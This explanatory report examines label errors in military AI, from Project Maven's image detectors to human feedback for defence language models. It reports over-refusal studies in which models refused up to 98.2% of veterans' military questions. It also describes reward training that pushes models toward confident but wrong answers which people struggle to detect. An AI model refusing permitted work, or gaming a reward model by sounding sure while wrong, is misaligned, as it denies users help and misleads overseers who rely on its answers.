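A team can instead label part of the data carefully and leave the rest out, which helps more the worse the labels on the full set would be. Saif and colleagues compared models trained on a random quarter of the images with clean labels to models trained on all the images with faulty labels. For burnt land with very coarse labels, the models trained on the clean quarter scored 14 points higher. With milder errors, those trained on the full faulty set did better, and on aerial land-cover images there was no clear difference.

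A random quarter of a military dataset might contain hardly any rocket launchers, so the team would have to add more images of them. A quarter of the images in Maven's first training sets would take about 3,700 hours to label at the pace Penquitt and colleagues recorded. The burnt-land dataset was far smaller, with 524 training images, so a larger project might need a smaller share.

### Comparison with better labelling

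Remedies for label errors look most effective when the errors are planted. Chadwick and Newman modified co-teaching to judge each object separately, which raised the score from 0.317 to 0.605 when they planted several kinds of error at a rate of 50%. On driving video that an existing detector had labelled automatically, the method raised the score only from 0.302 to 0.327, measured on a test set labelled by hand. An automatic labeller repeatedly misses the same kinds of vehicle, so its errors form a pattern, and co-teaching assumes that errors have no such pattern.

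Zhu and colleagues could compare their remedy with relabelling because their aerial dataset exists in two versions, with the same images but more careful labels in the newer one. Ordinary training scored 32.6 with the old labels and 34.9 with the new ones. Using the remedy with the old labels also gave 34.9, matching the gain from relabelling. Using it with the new labels gave 38.1, so better labels still added about 3 points.

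*Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026), a study of medical images, likewise argues that methods that only make training more tolerant of label errors leave those errors in the data, where they still limit the model's accuracy. Many remedies also depend on some careful labelling. Co-teaching needs an estimate of the error rate, loss correction needs separate rates for each class, and Bernhard and Schubert labelled 128 image tiles by hand to tune their method and another 128 to test it.

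None of these experiments used Maven's data, but the radar and drone tests are similar enough to suggest how a defence team should use its annotators' time. Training can tolerate many scattered errors, so paying annotators to find every one is poor value. Their time is better spent on look-alike vehicles, rare classes and the kinds of object they tend to miss.

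## How label errors distort testing

Researchers who deliberately add errors to training labels usually keep the test labels clean so they can measure the effect. Defence teams seldom have clean test labels. The same annotators often label both the training and test sets, using the same instructions, so both sets can contain the same errors. A test score only measures how well a detector agrees with the test labels, so a detector that repeats a shared error is marked correct.

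### Two detectors on one faulty test

Suppose a test set contains 100 vehicles, and the annotators labelled 80 of them. The other 20 are in shade or under trees. Detector A finds 72 of the labelled vehicles and 18 of the unlabelled ones, and raises 10 false alarms. Detector B learned from training labels with the same omissions, so it misses most vehicles in shade or under trees. It finds 78 of the labelled vehicles and 2 of the unlabelled ones, and raises 5 false alarms.

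To rank detectors by a single number, testers often use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times\text{correct detections}}{\text{detections reported}+\text{objects to find}}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is low.

| | A, true | A, measured | B, true | B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 90 | 72 | 80 | 78 |
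| Detections reported | 100 | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Objects to find | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Precision | 90% | 72% | 94% | 92% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 80% | 98% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A is the better detector, but B scores much higher on the test because the test counts A's 18 extra vehicles as false alarms. If A found another vehicle in the shade, its score would fall further. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on this test will end up with a detector like B.

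B wins because the omissions follow a pattern. If the annotators had skipped 20 vehicles at random, in both training and testing, B would not have been trained to ignore vehicles in shade. It might have found 64 of the labelled vehicles and 16 of the others, or 80% of each group. Its measured F1 would then be 0.78, and A would still win with 0.80, though by a smaller margin than the true one.

A tester can catch much of this problem by checking the boxes that the test counts as false alarms. A has 28 and B has 7, and checking all 35 reveals at least 18 of the 20 missing vehicles. If the two that B found are among the 18 that A found, adding the 18 to the labels gives A a score of 0.91 and B a score of 0.87. Both scores are slightly too high, because the check misses vehicles that neither detector found.

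### When repeating an error raises the score

Wrong class names distort scores in a similar way. Suppose a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong. For the objects with wrong labels, let $h$ be the share where the model repeats the wrong label, and $t$ the share where it gives the true class. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}=e\,(h-t).$$

The score is too high whenever the model repeats more label errors than it corrects. If every canvas-covered truck is labeled a bus and the detector also calls each one a bus, then $h=1$ and $t=0$, so its score is too high by the full $e$.

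Random label errors lower the scores of good models but don't change their ranking. With two classes and 10% of the labels flipped at random, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores about 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores about 82%. Because the gap shrinks from five points to four, testers need more examples to be sure which model is better.

The formula also bounds the error that wrong class names can introduce when two models are compared on the same objects. Since $h-t$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, the measured gap between the models differs from the true gap by at most $2e$. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a true lead of more than 6 points can't disappear, but a lead of 2 points can.

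Cook and Klawa planted systematic errors in a training set and raised the share of wrong labels in steps. When they planted the same errors in the validation data, which developers use to monitor training, the models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong. But Cook and Klawa do not name the dataset or the model, describe which labels they changed, or give figures for the models' true accuracy.

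How much label errors distort measured accuracy depends heavily on their pattern. If 25% of the labels are wrong and a model agrees with 95% of all labels, including 95% of the wrong ones, its measured accuracy is 95% but its true accuracy is about 71%. If the wrong labels were instead random flips between two classes, a model that was right about every object would score only 75%, and its developers would notice. The models in this experiment must therefore have learned most of the planted errors. The experiment shows that shared errors can hide a bad model, but it does not show how often real annotators make errors that are so easy to learn.

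### A real test set with shared errors

The best evidence on real annotators comes from office documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against the American tobacco industry. Researchers use the collection to test models that sort documents into 16 classes, such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers checked every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about.

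About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About 5.2% of the pages fitted none of the classes, 3.8% belonged in a different class, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The dataset's creators had never published definitions of the classes. The errors followed the same pattern in the training, validation and test data. Of the pages labelled "letter" that the team moved to another class, 84% were memos.

The best published accuracy on this dataset is 98.8%. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, a model that always chose the right class could score at most about 96%, because 3.8% of the labels are wrong. A model that scores 98.8% disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels, so it must repeat more than two-thirds of those errors. Part of the apparent progress on this test therefore comes from models reproducing the label errors more closely.

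About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, such as the same form filled in with different values, which makes the problem worse. A model can memorise the wrong label on the training copy and be marked correct for repeating it on the test copy. In drone video, keeping whole flights out of the training data prevents this, but it doesn't help when annotators apply the same wrong rule to every flight.

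Software would not have found most of these errors. Larson and Leach show that a model trained on the faulty labels assigns them high probability, so confident learning, which looks for labels with low probability, would flag few of them. But a team could have discovered the problem without checking all 400,000 pages. In an earlier study, the researchers had checked 16,000 training pages and estimated an error rate of 8.1%, not counting pages that fitted several classes. The full check of the training pages found 9.0%.

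Correcting a dataset can also raise scores. Larson and Leach retrained 13 models after correcting the labels, removing duplicates and making other repairs. All 13 became more accurate, by 0.9 to 2.9 points, though the label corrections alone may not explain the gain.

### Whether the best model still wins

A buyer choosing between detectors may not care if every score is 5 points too high, as long as the best detector still ranks first. Two large audits of test sets examined whether label errors change the ranking.

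The earlier study predates today's general-purpose vision models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They used a method called confident learning to flag suspect labels, then had five Mechanical Turk workers review each label in a subset of those flagged. About half of the reviewed labels were wrong. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of quick sketches.

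For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the study found errors in about 6% of the test labels. Experts then reviewed 1,000 images that the software had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which would bring the total close to 20%. But more than half of these problem images showed two valid classes, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a plainly wrong label with a clear replacement.

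Correcting the label errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. On those images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first with the wrong labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. The large models had apparently learned the annotators' habits better than the small ones.

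These images made up 2.9% of the test set, so by the formula above they could shift the gap between two models by no more than about 6 points. To simulate a test set with more label errors, the researchers removed correctly labelled images at random. Once the corrected images made up 9% of what remained, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 in true accuracy, although ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels.

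The reversal is probably exaggerated. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50's predictions to find suspect labels in ImageNet, and they counted a label as correctable only if the workers preferred the software's suggestion. The set therefore favours images on which ResNet-50 was right and the label was wrong, which gives similar models an advantage. ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second. The audit is good evidence that models learn label errors, but weaker evidence that small models are a safer choice when labels are bad.

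In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on their relabelled images, against both the old and the new labels. The scores are average precision, on a scale of 100. They concluded that the new labels change the scores but mostly preserve the rankings. On COCO, the everyday photographs, every score was lower with the new labels, by between 0.1 and 5.2 points. The same detector stayed in first place, and two pairs of adjacent detectors swapped places. Results on the street scenes were less stable. The first three detectors in the table were trained on each dataset's own labels. The others are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever class a user names in text.

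| Detector | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, old labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLO-World | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

On KITTI, Grounding DINO rose from fourth place under the old labels to first under the new ones. Like detector A, it had lost points for finding objects that the annotators had skipped. The three detectors trained on KITTI had learned to skip those objects too. Those three stayed in almost the same order, but RT-DETR's lead over Faster R-CNN shrank from 13 points to less than one, so a buyer who had paid extra for that lead would have gained almost nothing.

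The old KITTI labels are a fair test for someone who doesn't need to detect objects in the areas the annotators deliberately left out. The new labels are a much better test for an analyst looking for distant vehicles.

Together, the two audits suggest that a ranking is fairly reliable when label errors are scattered, or few compared with the gaps between the models' scores. It is also fairly reliable when all the models learned from the same faulty labels, although the size of the gaps may then mean little. A ranking is least reliable when errors are common and follow a pattern that only some of the models have learned. That could easily happen in a defence competition. If one company trains on the government's labels and another enters a general-purpose model, a test set labelled by the same annotators will favour the first company, whichever detector is better in the field.

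### The vehicles that Google's model found

Project Maven may have produced a real example of detector A. The student essay *Project Maven* (Harvard Business School, 2018), by a former US Army officer, quotes the Google engineer Reza Ghanadan as writing that in several cases the model had detected, with over 90% confidence, vehicles that were "missed by expert labelers". The essay cites Kate Conger's Gizmodo article of 1 June 2018. Quartz reported that Gizmodo had obtained emails from Google managers, so the remark probably comes from one of those emails.

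If Google scored the model against those experts' labels, each of these vehicles would have counted as a false alarm until somebody rechecked the image. Somebody evidently did, and the case shows the value of reviewing false alarms in which the model had high confidence.

But "several cases" is weak evidence of the model's overall quality. The quotation doesn't give the number of confident detections that were wrong or identify who decided the vehicles were real. It is also unclear who the expert labellers were. The Intercept describes crowd workers labelling Google's first Maven images, and few people would call those workers experts. Google may have had a second set of labels from military analysts, or Ghanadan may have used the word loosely. The remark also comes from an engineer at the company that built the model.

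### Accreditation at NGA

NGA's pilot scheme for accrediting models, A-GAIM, has covered at least one model used in Maven. Defense One quotes Whitworth, then NGA's director, as promising a "standardized evaluation framework" that would manage risk, recognise good models and identify areas for improvement. GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* reports him saying that the pilot should give everyone the same standards for distinction, accuracy, precision and locational error.

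Common standards are useful, but most of these quantities come from comparing a model's output with labels. Two programmes that both report 90% precision are comparable only if their test labels are equally good. In the earlier example, an accreditor who set a minimum F1 of 0.85 would pass detector B and fail detector A.

NGA's public statements about the pilot don't mention an independent check of test labels, though its review of test procedures could include one. The agency seems to have published no results or detailed criteria since it reported its first two accreditations in May 2025, so it is unclear whether the scheme is still a pilot or how many of Maven's models it has assessed.

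Whitworth also told reporters that clever adversaries would try to confuse the training data, and that he trusted analysts with decades of experience to recognise this quickly and have the model recalibrated. These analysts may well notice when a model starts behaving oddly in use. An error shared by the training and test labels is harder to notice because the model behaves as it did in testing. Analysts would have to check the test labels to find it.

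### Pentagon rules and testers

The Pentagon's wider rules cover testing in general terms. Its ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for testing throughout a system's life and for auditable data sources. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but a detector that only helps analysts watch video probably falls outside the directive. Neither document requires anyone outside a project to check its test labels, though auditable data makes such a check possible.

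In December 2024 the Pentagon also issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, in which military users try out a system in realistic conditions. Such tests can avoid the problem of bad labels. If testers park 20 trucks under trees and record where they are, they know how many the detector should find. But if they score the system on recorded video of a place they have never been, they depend on labels again. It is unclear whether testers working under the manual have those labels checked independently.

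The office that oversees operational testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has also lost many of its staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The Pentagon said the office had duplicated other work and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Operational testing continues because the armed services have their own test organisations. But the office is independent of the programmes whose tests it oversees, and with about half the staff it has less time to question a contractor's labels.

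A small second team could run a basic check by relabeling 500 test frames. At the six minutes per image that Penquitt and colleagues recorded for KITTI, this would take 50 hours of work and cost about $5,000 if cleared workers cost $100 an hour. The team should label the frames without seeing the original labels and, for a class such as "military truck", use reports from the ground. Otherwise it could approve the original team's mistakes, as the sample check of Lavender may have done.

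## Labels for language models used in defence

A second team can check the labels on drone frames by relabelling them, because each vehicle is either there or not. Answers from language models are harder to check, since a question about how an enemy might attack a base has several good answers and many plausible bad ones. The US military now uses these models widely. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its staff portal, which already had Gemini, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). In September officials described early deployments of leading models tuned for military use, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

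### Examples, comparisons and scoring guides

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then use human judgments to teach it to answer questions well. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample questions, and training makes each word of those answers more probable. If an answer contains a mistake, the model learns to imitate the mistake. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialist task, so a few writers can have a large influence.

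Writing good answers is slow, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Developers therefore also show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and can then score any answer. Developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices.

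Raters can also work from a scoring guide. For a question about treating a wounded soldier, the guide might give points for stopping the bleeding first and take points off for a wrong dose. A person or another language model, called a judge model, can apply the guide. Developers use the scores for training and testing.

### From choices to rewards

Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

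$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%. For an observed share of choices $p$, the formula implies a reward difference of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Suppose careful raters would prefer A 90% of the time, a difference of $\ln 9$, or 2.2. The actual raters make random slips and pick the wrong answer 20% of the time. They choose A with probability

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74,$$

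so the fitted difference is only about 1.0. A still has the higher reward, but its lead has halved. Larger differences shrink even more:

| Careful raters prefer A | True difference | Actual raters choose A | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 56% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 74% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 79% | 1.3 |

If answer B contains a mistake that could kill someone, careful raters might reject it 99% of the time. When raters slip at random, the reward model scores B only slightly below an answer that careful raters would reject 90% of the time. A developer who knows the slip rate can recover the true preference with the correction used for detectors. For example, if raters slip 20% of the time and reject an answer 74% of the time, the true rejection rate is $(0.74-0.2)/(1-0.4)=0.9$.

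### Habits that raters share

This correction can't be made when raters share a habit that nobody has measured. Suppose they favour answers that sound confident, and they are comparing a cautious, correct answer A with a confident, wrong answer B. Careful raters would put A ahead by 0.8 and choose it 69% of the time. If a confident tone adds 1.5 to B's score among the actual raters, the difference becomes $0.8-1.5=-0.7$, and they choose A only 33% of the time. The reward model therefore learns to score the wrong answer higher, whereas the random slips only narrowed A's lead.

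Training then spreads the habit of sounding confident to any subject, including ones that no rater ever saw. By contrast, a detector that mistakes canvas-covered trucks for buses is wrong only about those trucks. It is also easier for a language model to learn to sound sure than to be right. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that training on rewards can produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. Changing "possibly" to "is" in an intelligence summary would be such an error, and the reader may not have time to check the original report.

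A team can test whether raters' departures from a reference answer are random. If two raters depart from it independently, on shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of the items, they should disagree with each other on a share

$$e_1(1-e_2)+e_2(1-e_1).$$

If two raters each depart from a reference on 20% of items, and do so independently, they should disagree with each other on 32%. If they disagree on only 15%, many of their departures must fall on the same items. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) applied this test to ten experts who judged the same 200 pairs of charts showing electron energies in materials, with a simple numerical score as the reference. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than independent errors would predict. The study concludes that the experts shared a criterion they could apply but not write down. The calculation cannot establish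 whether a shared criterion is knowledge or bias, so for military questions someone would still have to compare the raters' choices with doctrine or with what happened.

### What expert raters add

Recent studies show that specialists often disagree with crowd workers and with one another, although they should be better at spotting confident mistakes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had rated each comparison. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, though in some of these cases one expert probably chose a winner and the other a tie. On 2,885 comparisons, the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these.

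Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order, because their differences largely cancelled out in the averages. With ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching groups would change the order. The choice of raters probably matters more for a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons, although Jha did not train one to test this. The reversals also do not prove that the experts were right, since there was no independent answer key.

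Crowd workers can also agree with one another while judging something different from what experts judge. In ratings of machine-written summaries, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that each crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.6 with the average of the other workers' scores. The crowd's overall scores correlated at only 0.07 with the experts'.

Judge models do not remove this problem. The three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. They also reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the two answers. A company that reports how often its judge model agrees with people should therefore say who those people were, and show the judge each pair of answers in both orders.

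Jafari and colleagues studied expert disagreement where mistakes can be fatal. Three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 answers from language models to invented messages about mental health. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

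Interviews suggested that the three raters had different but coherent priorities, such as keeping the patient safe, keeping the patient engaged, or taking account of culture. Training a model on the average of their scores could push it toward an answer that none of them would give. Three people are too few to show how common such disagreements are, but military planners and lawyers might well disagree in the same way about how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Recording the disagreement, as soft labels do, would at least stop a developer from mistaking an average for a consensus.

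Raters' expertise also has to match the question. In a small exercise for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed 20 questions on which their scores had differed sharply from a model's. They switched to the model's answer more often on subjects close to their field than on subjects within it. Some of these switches may have been improvements, because the model's explanation could clarify details. In defence, few people have both a security clearance and exactly the right specialism, so many raters will be judging questions just outside their field.

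### Defense Llama

In November 2024, the data-labelling company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for users such as military planners and intelligence analysts. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning on military doctrine, humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, followed by human feedback to adjust the model's tone. Dan Tadross of Scale said that for a given response, "you provide the type of response that you would have preferred". His team built many of these examples from the intelligence agencies' style guides.

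A style guide helps raters judge tone, but not whether advice about a weapon is correct. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) credits the company's own data service and a collaboration with unnamed "defense experts". It does not identify who wrote or rated the answers, or explain what happened when they disagreed.

Tadross also wanted the model to refuse less often. He said an officer who asks for a plan, even in an exercise, and is advised to seek diplomacy will "slam the laptop closed". That is a reasonable complaint about a planning tool, but raters who reward answers over refusals also need to recognise when a question gives too little information to answer.

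A sample answer on Scale's website suggested three guided bombs for destroying a concrete building with little harm to its surroundings. Munitions and targeting specialists told The Intercept (2024) that the answer contained technical errors and that the question made little sense without details of the building. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said it "completely fails". N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs a weapons research firm, warned that a non-specialist would be less likely to question the wrong technical data. The same would apply to an ordinary crowd worker comparing two such answers.

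Scale replied that the hypothetical example did not represent the deployed model's output, and later captioned it "for demo purposes only". In a live demonstration for DefenseScoop, the model answered a similar question by listing factors to consider, including the distance to civilian buildings. The criticism is therefore good evidence that the advertisement was careless, but it does not establish the model's error rate. It also suggests that nobody with the relevant expertise checked the answer before the company displayed it.

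### EdgeRunner's tests

The company EdgeRunner AI has published much more about who wrote its tests. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe a model small enough to run on a laptop without a network connection. They took a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to adapt and trained it on 1.6 million records. Language models wrote the questions and answers from military documents, and another model accepted, repaired or discarded each pair.

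People had a larger role in the tests. In a "gold" test, specialists write every question and answer without AI. In a "silver" test, AI helps produce the items and specialists check them. A former Army cyber expert wrote the 142 gold items on cyber operations. Three Army officers with more than 45 years' combined experience checked the silver tests, which had 180 items on infantry and related work, 446 on battlefield medicine and 5,000 on general military knowledge. The paper gives no figures for how often the officers disagreed, and does not mention medical training among their qualifications.

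A judge model compared the answers with the reference answers. The paper says that EdgeRunner's model matched or exceeded OpenAI's GPT-5 on most of the tests. The two models were compared on four tests, each at three settings for how long the models reason. EdgeRunner's model clearly won three of these twelve comparisons and clearly lost two, and the other seven showed no clear difference. At the longest setting, it made about 35% fewer errors than GPT-5 on the infantry test but 69% more on the medical one. A comparison may be unclear only because the test was short. On the 142 cyber items, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors at the middle setting, but even that difference could have been due to chance.

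The silver tests may also favour EdgeRunner, because the company produced them with the same system that wrote its training data. It used substantially different prompts and removed overlapping items, but its model could still have learned what that system usually includes in a complete answer, which GPT-5 had no chance to learn. The cyber test avoids this problem because a person wrote it from scratch, but it is too small to show whether the silver tests favour EdgeRunner.

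For a later test, Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might refuse to answer. The main author had served in the Special Forces for 20 years. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, report that models refused up to 98.2% of these questions. They also had language models write 1,500 variations. Models that answered more of the veterans' questions generally answered more of the variations too, but the rates differed greatly. GPT-4.1, for example, answered 12.5% of the originals and 47.3% of the variations. The variations could help to rank models, but they would badly understate how often a soldier gets a refusal.

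A judge model working alone often marked full answers as refusals, apparently because the violent content triggered its own safety training. FitzGerald and colleagues therefore first searched each response for phrases such as "I can't" and sent only the matches to the judge. Any two of the three judge models they compared then agreed at least 98.6% of the time. They concluded that the choice of judge hardly mattered, but they have not yet measured the judges' accuracy against human labels. The test also measures only whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right.

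### The foreign-policy benchmark

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure what models tend to recommend on questions that have no right answer for a specialist to supply. Scale AI developed the benchmark with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Scale's team of postdoctoral researchers and advanced PhD students wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario was reviewed by at least two people who had not written it, who removed leading language and made sure that every option was realistic. Inserting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

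The researchers tested seven models from 2024. When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. When a threat of force was added as a third option, Gemini mostly chose the threat. Its apparent aggressiveness depended partly on which options the researchers offered, much as a detector's output depends on its class list. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) have since published a version with eight models in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia.

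This is useful evidence that models treat countries differently, but not that any particular recommendation is wrong. The reviewers checked the wording but did not vote on the best response, so there was no expert disagreement to settle. Jensen and colleagues suggest giving the same scenarios to scholars and foreign-policy officials. That would show whether a model is more hawkish than the people it advises, and how much those people differ. Until that is done, a developer who used the scores to make a model less escalatory would be choosing a policy as well as correcting a bias.

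### Who rates models for classified use

The public record is much thinner for the largest military language-model projects. The Intercept sued for contract documents and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They cover agreements that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for military uses and hoped for "iterative refinement" of their models in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A later amendment lets OpenAI place engineers with military units. The article does not report who writes the test items, who rates the answers or how disagreements are resolved.

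One document lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the work OpenAI would deliver, and defines these models as having "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) recounts a dispute over the document's status. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it was a draft and that it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains the phrase. The agreement of 27 February 2026 still has the heading about testing and refinement, but the government has redacted all the text beneath it. The Intercept discloses that it is separately suing OpenAI over copyright.

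A target for refusals would affect raters directly. If their instructions treat every refusal as a failure, they will rate a guess above an admission that the evidence is too weak. It is unknown whether any rater of a classified model has such instructions.

Secrecy will also limit who can do the rating. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Pentagon plans to have companies train models on classified data in accredited data centres, where company staff would get access only in rare cases and with clearances. Someone else would then have to write and compare most of the answers that involve secret material. Crowd workers like Appen's Somali transcribers could not do this, but military staff and cleared contractors could, or judge models could do more of it.

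The Pentagon could reveal more about its raters without exposing secrets. It could publish how many people rated a model, what relevant experience they had, and how often they agreed on each broad subject. EdgeRunner keeps its main military tests private for security reasons but invites any US service member or civil servant to request an audit of them. A similar arrangement for the models on classified networks would let a combat medic check the medical answers.

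## What the record of fielded systems shows

Outsiders know very little about how language models on classified networks perform in use. They know more about Project Maven's image models, mostly because Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote a 2026 book, *Project Maven*, for which she talked to the people who built and used them. Her reporting leaves little doubt that some of the labels were bad. She told The Wire China that the project first used volunteers from the armed services, that their labels were inconsistent, and that some volunteers got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The project then tried a series of companies, with varying success. Manson says labelling problems continue.

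It is much harder to show that bad labels caused a particular failure. A detector can also fail because the scenes differ from its training images, the object is hidden from the camera, or the software doesn't work with a unit's equipment. Even a correct detection can lead to a bad decision if other intelligence is out of date or people approve targets in a hurry.

### The first deployment in Somalia

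Maven's first algorithms reached US special operators at Baledogle airfield in Somalia in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, and that someone on the project knew a commander there. The software examined each video frame separately, so the box around an object vanished whenever the detector missed that object in a later frame. It also marked far too many things. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. Kraus adds that the operators disconnected it.

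Boxes can flicker even when the training labels are good. If a detector finds a truck in 80% of the frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, independently from frame to frame, the truck's box will vanish about five times a second. Software that keeps the box on screen through short gaps would fix much of this without relabeling. Labels could still have contributed, because randomly missing boxes in the training data lower a detector's scores, and scores close to the cut-off cross it more often.

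Poor integration was part of the problem. The team had to install the algorithms on older military systems, with many security checks and no cloud service. It later sent someone who understood video analysis to work with the analysts on adjusting how the software displayed its detections. For instance, a solid blob could hide a weapon on a person's shoulder, while an outline would not. The analysts started using the software again, and during a live raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of them had seen. Even then, according to Kraus, more than half of its detections were wrong.

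Some of the early mistakes seem more likely than others to have come from labelling errors. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, describes algorithms that mistook clouds for flying school buses. An annotator is unlikely to have labelled a cloud as a bus, so the training frames probably contained too few clouds. In Afghanistan the following year, the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. A tired annotator could make those mistakes on a blurred frame, but so could a model trained on correct labels.

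*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's models first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, but does not give the dates of the footage. If the models trained on this footage before the deployment, unfamiliar terrain is a less likely explanation for the failure there, and labels and integration are more likely ones.

### Accuracy in tests and in new terrain

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation based in North Carolina, developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University paper. At the corps's base in the summer of 2020, software scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Bloomberg described this scene in a report that OODA Loop's *AI Warfare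 Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* excerpted on 29 February 2024.

The best-known comparison between Maven and people comes from the same Bloomberg report. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's analysts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. Manson gives further figures in her book and interviews, and some of them appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

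| Setting | Reported accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First models, in unfamiliar terrain | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tests reported in February 2024 | About 60% (analysts 84%) | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

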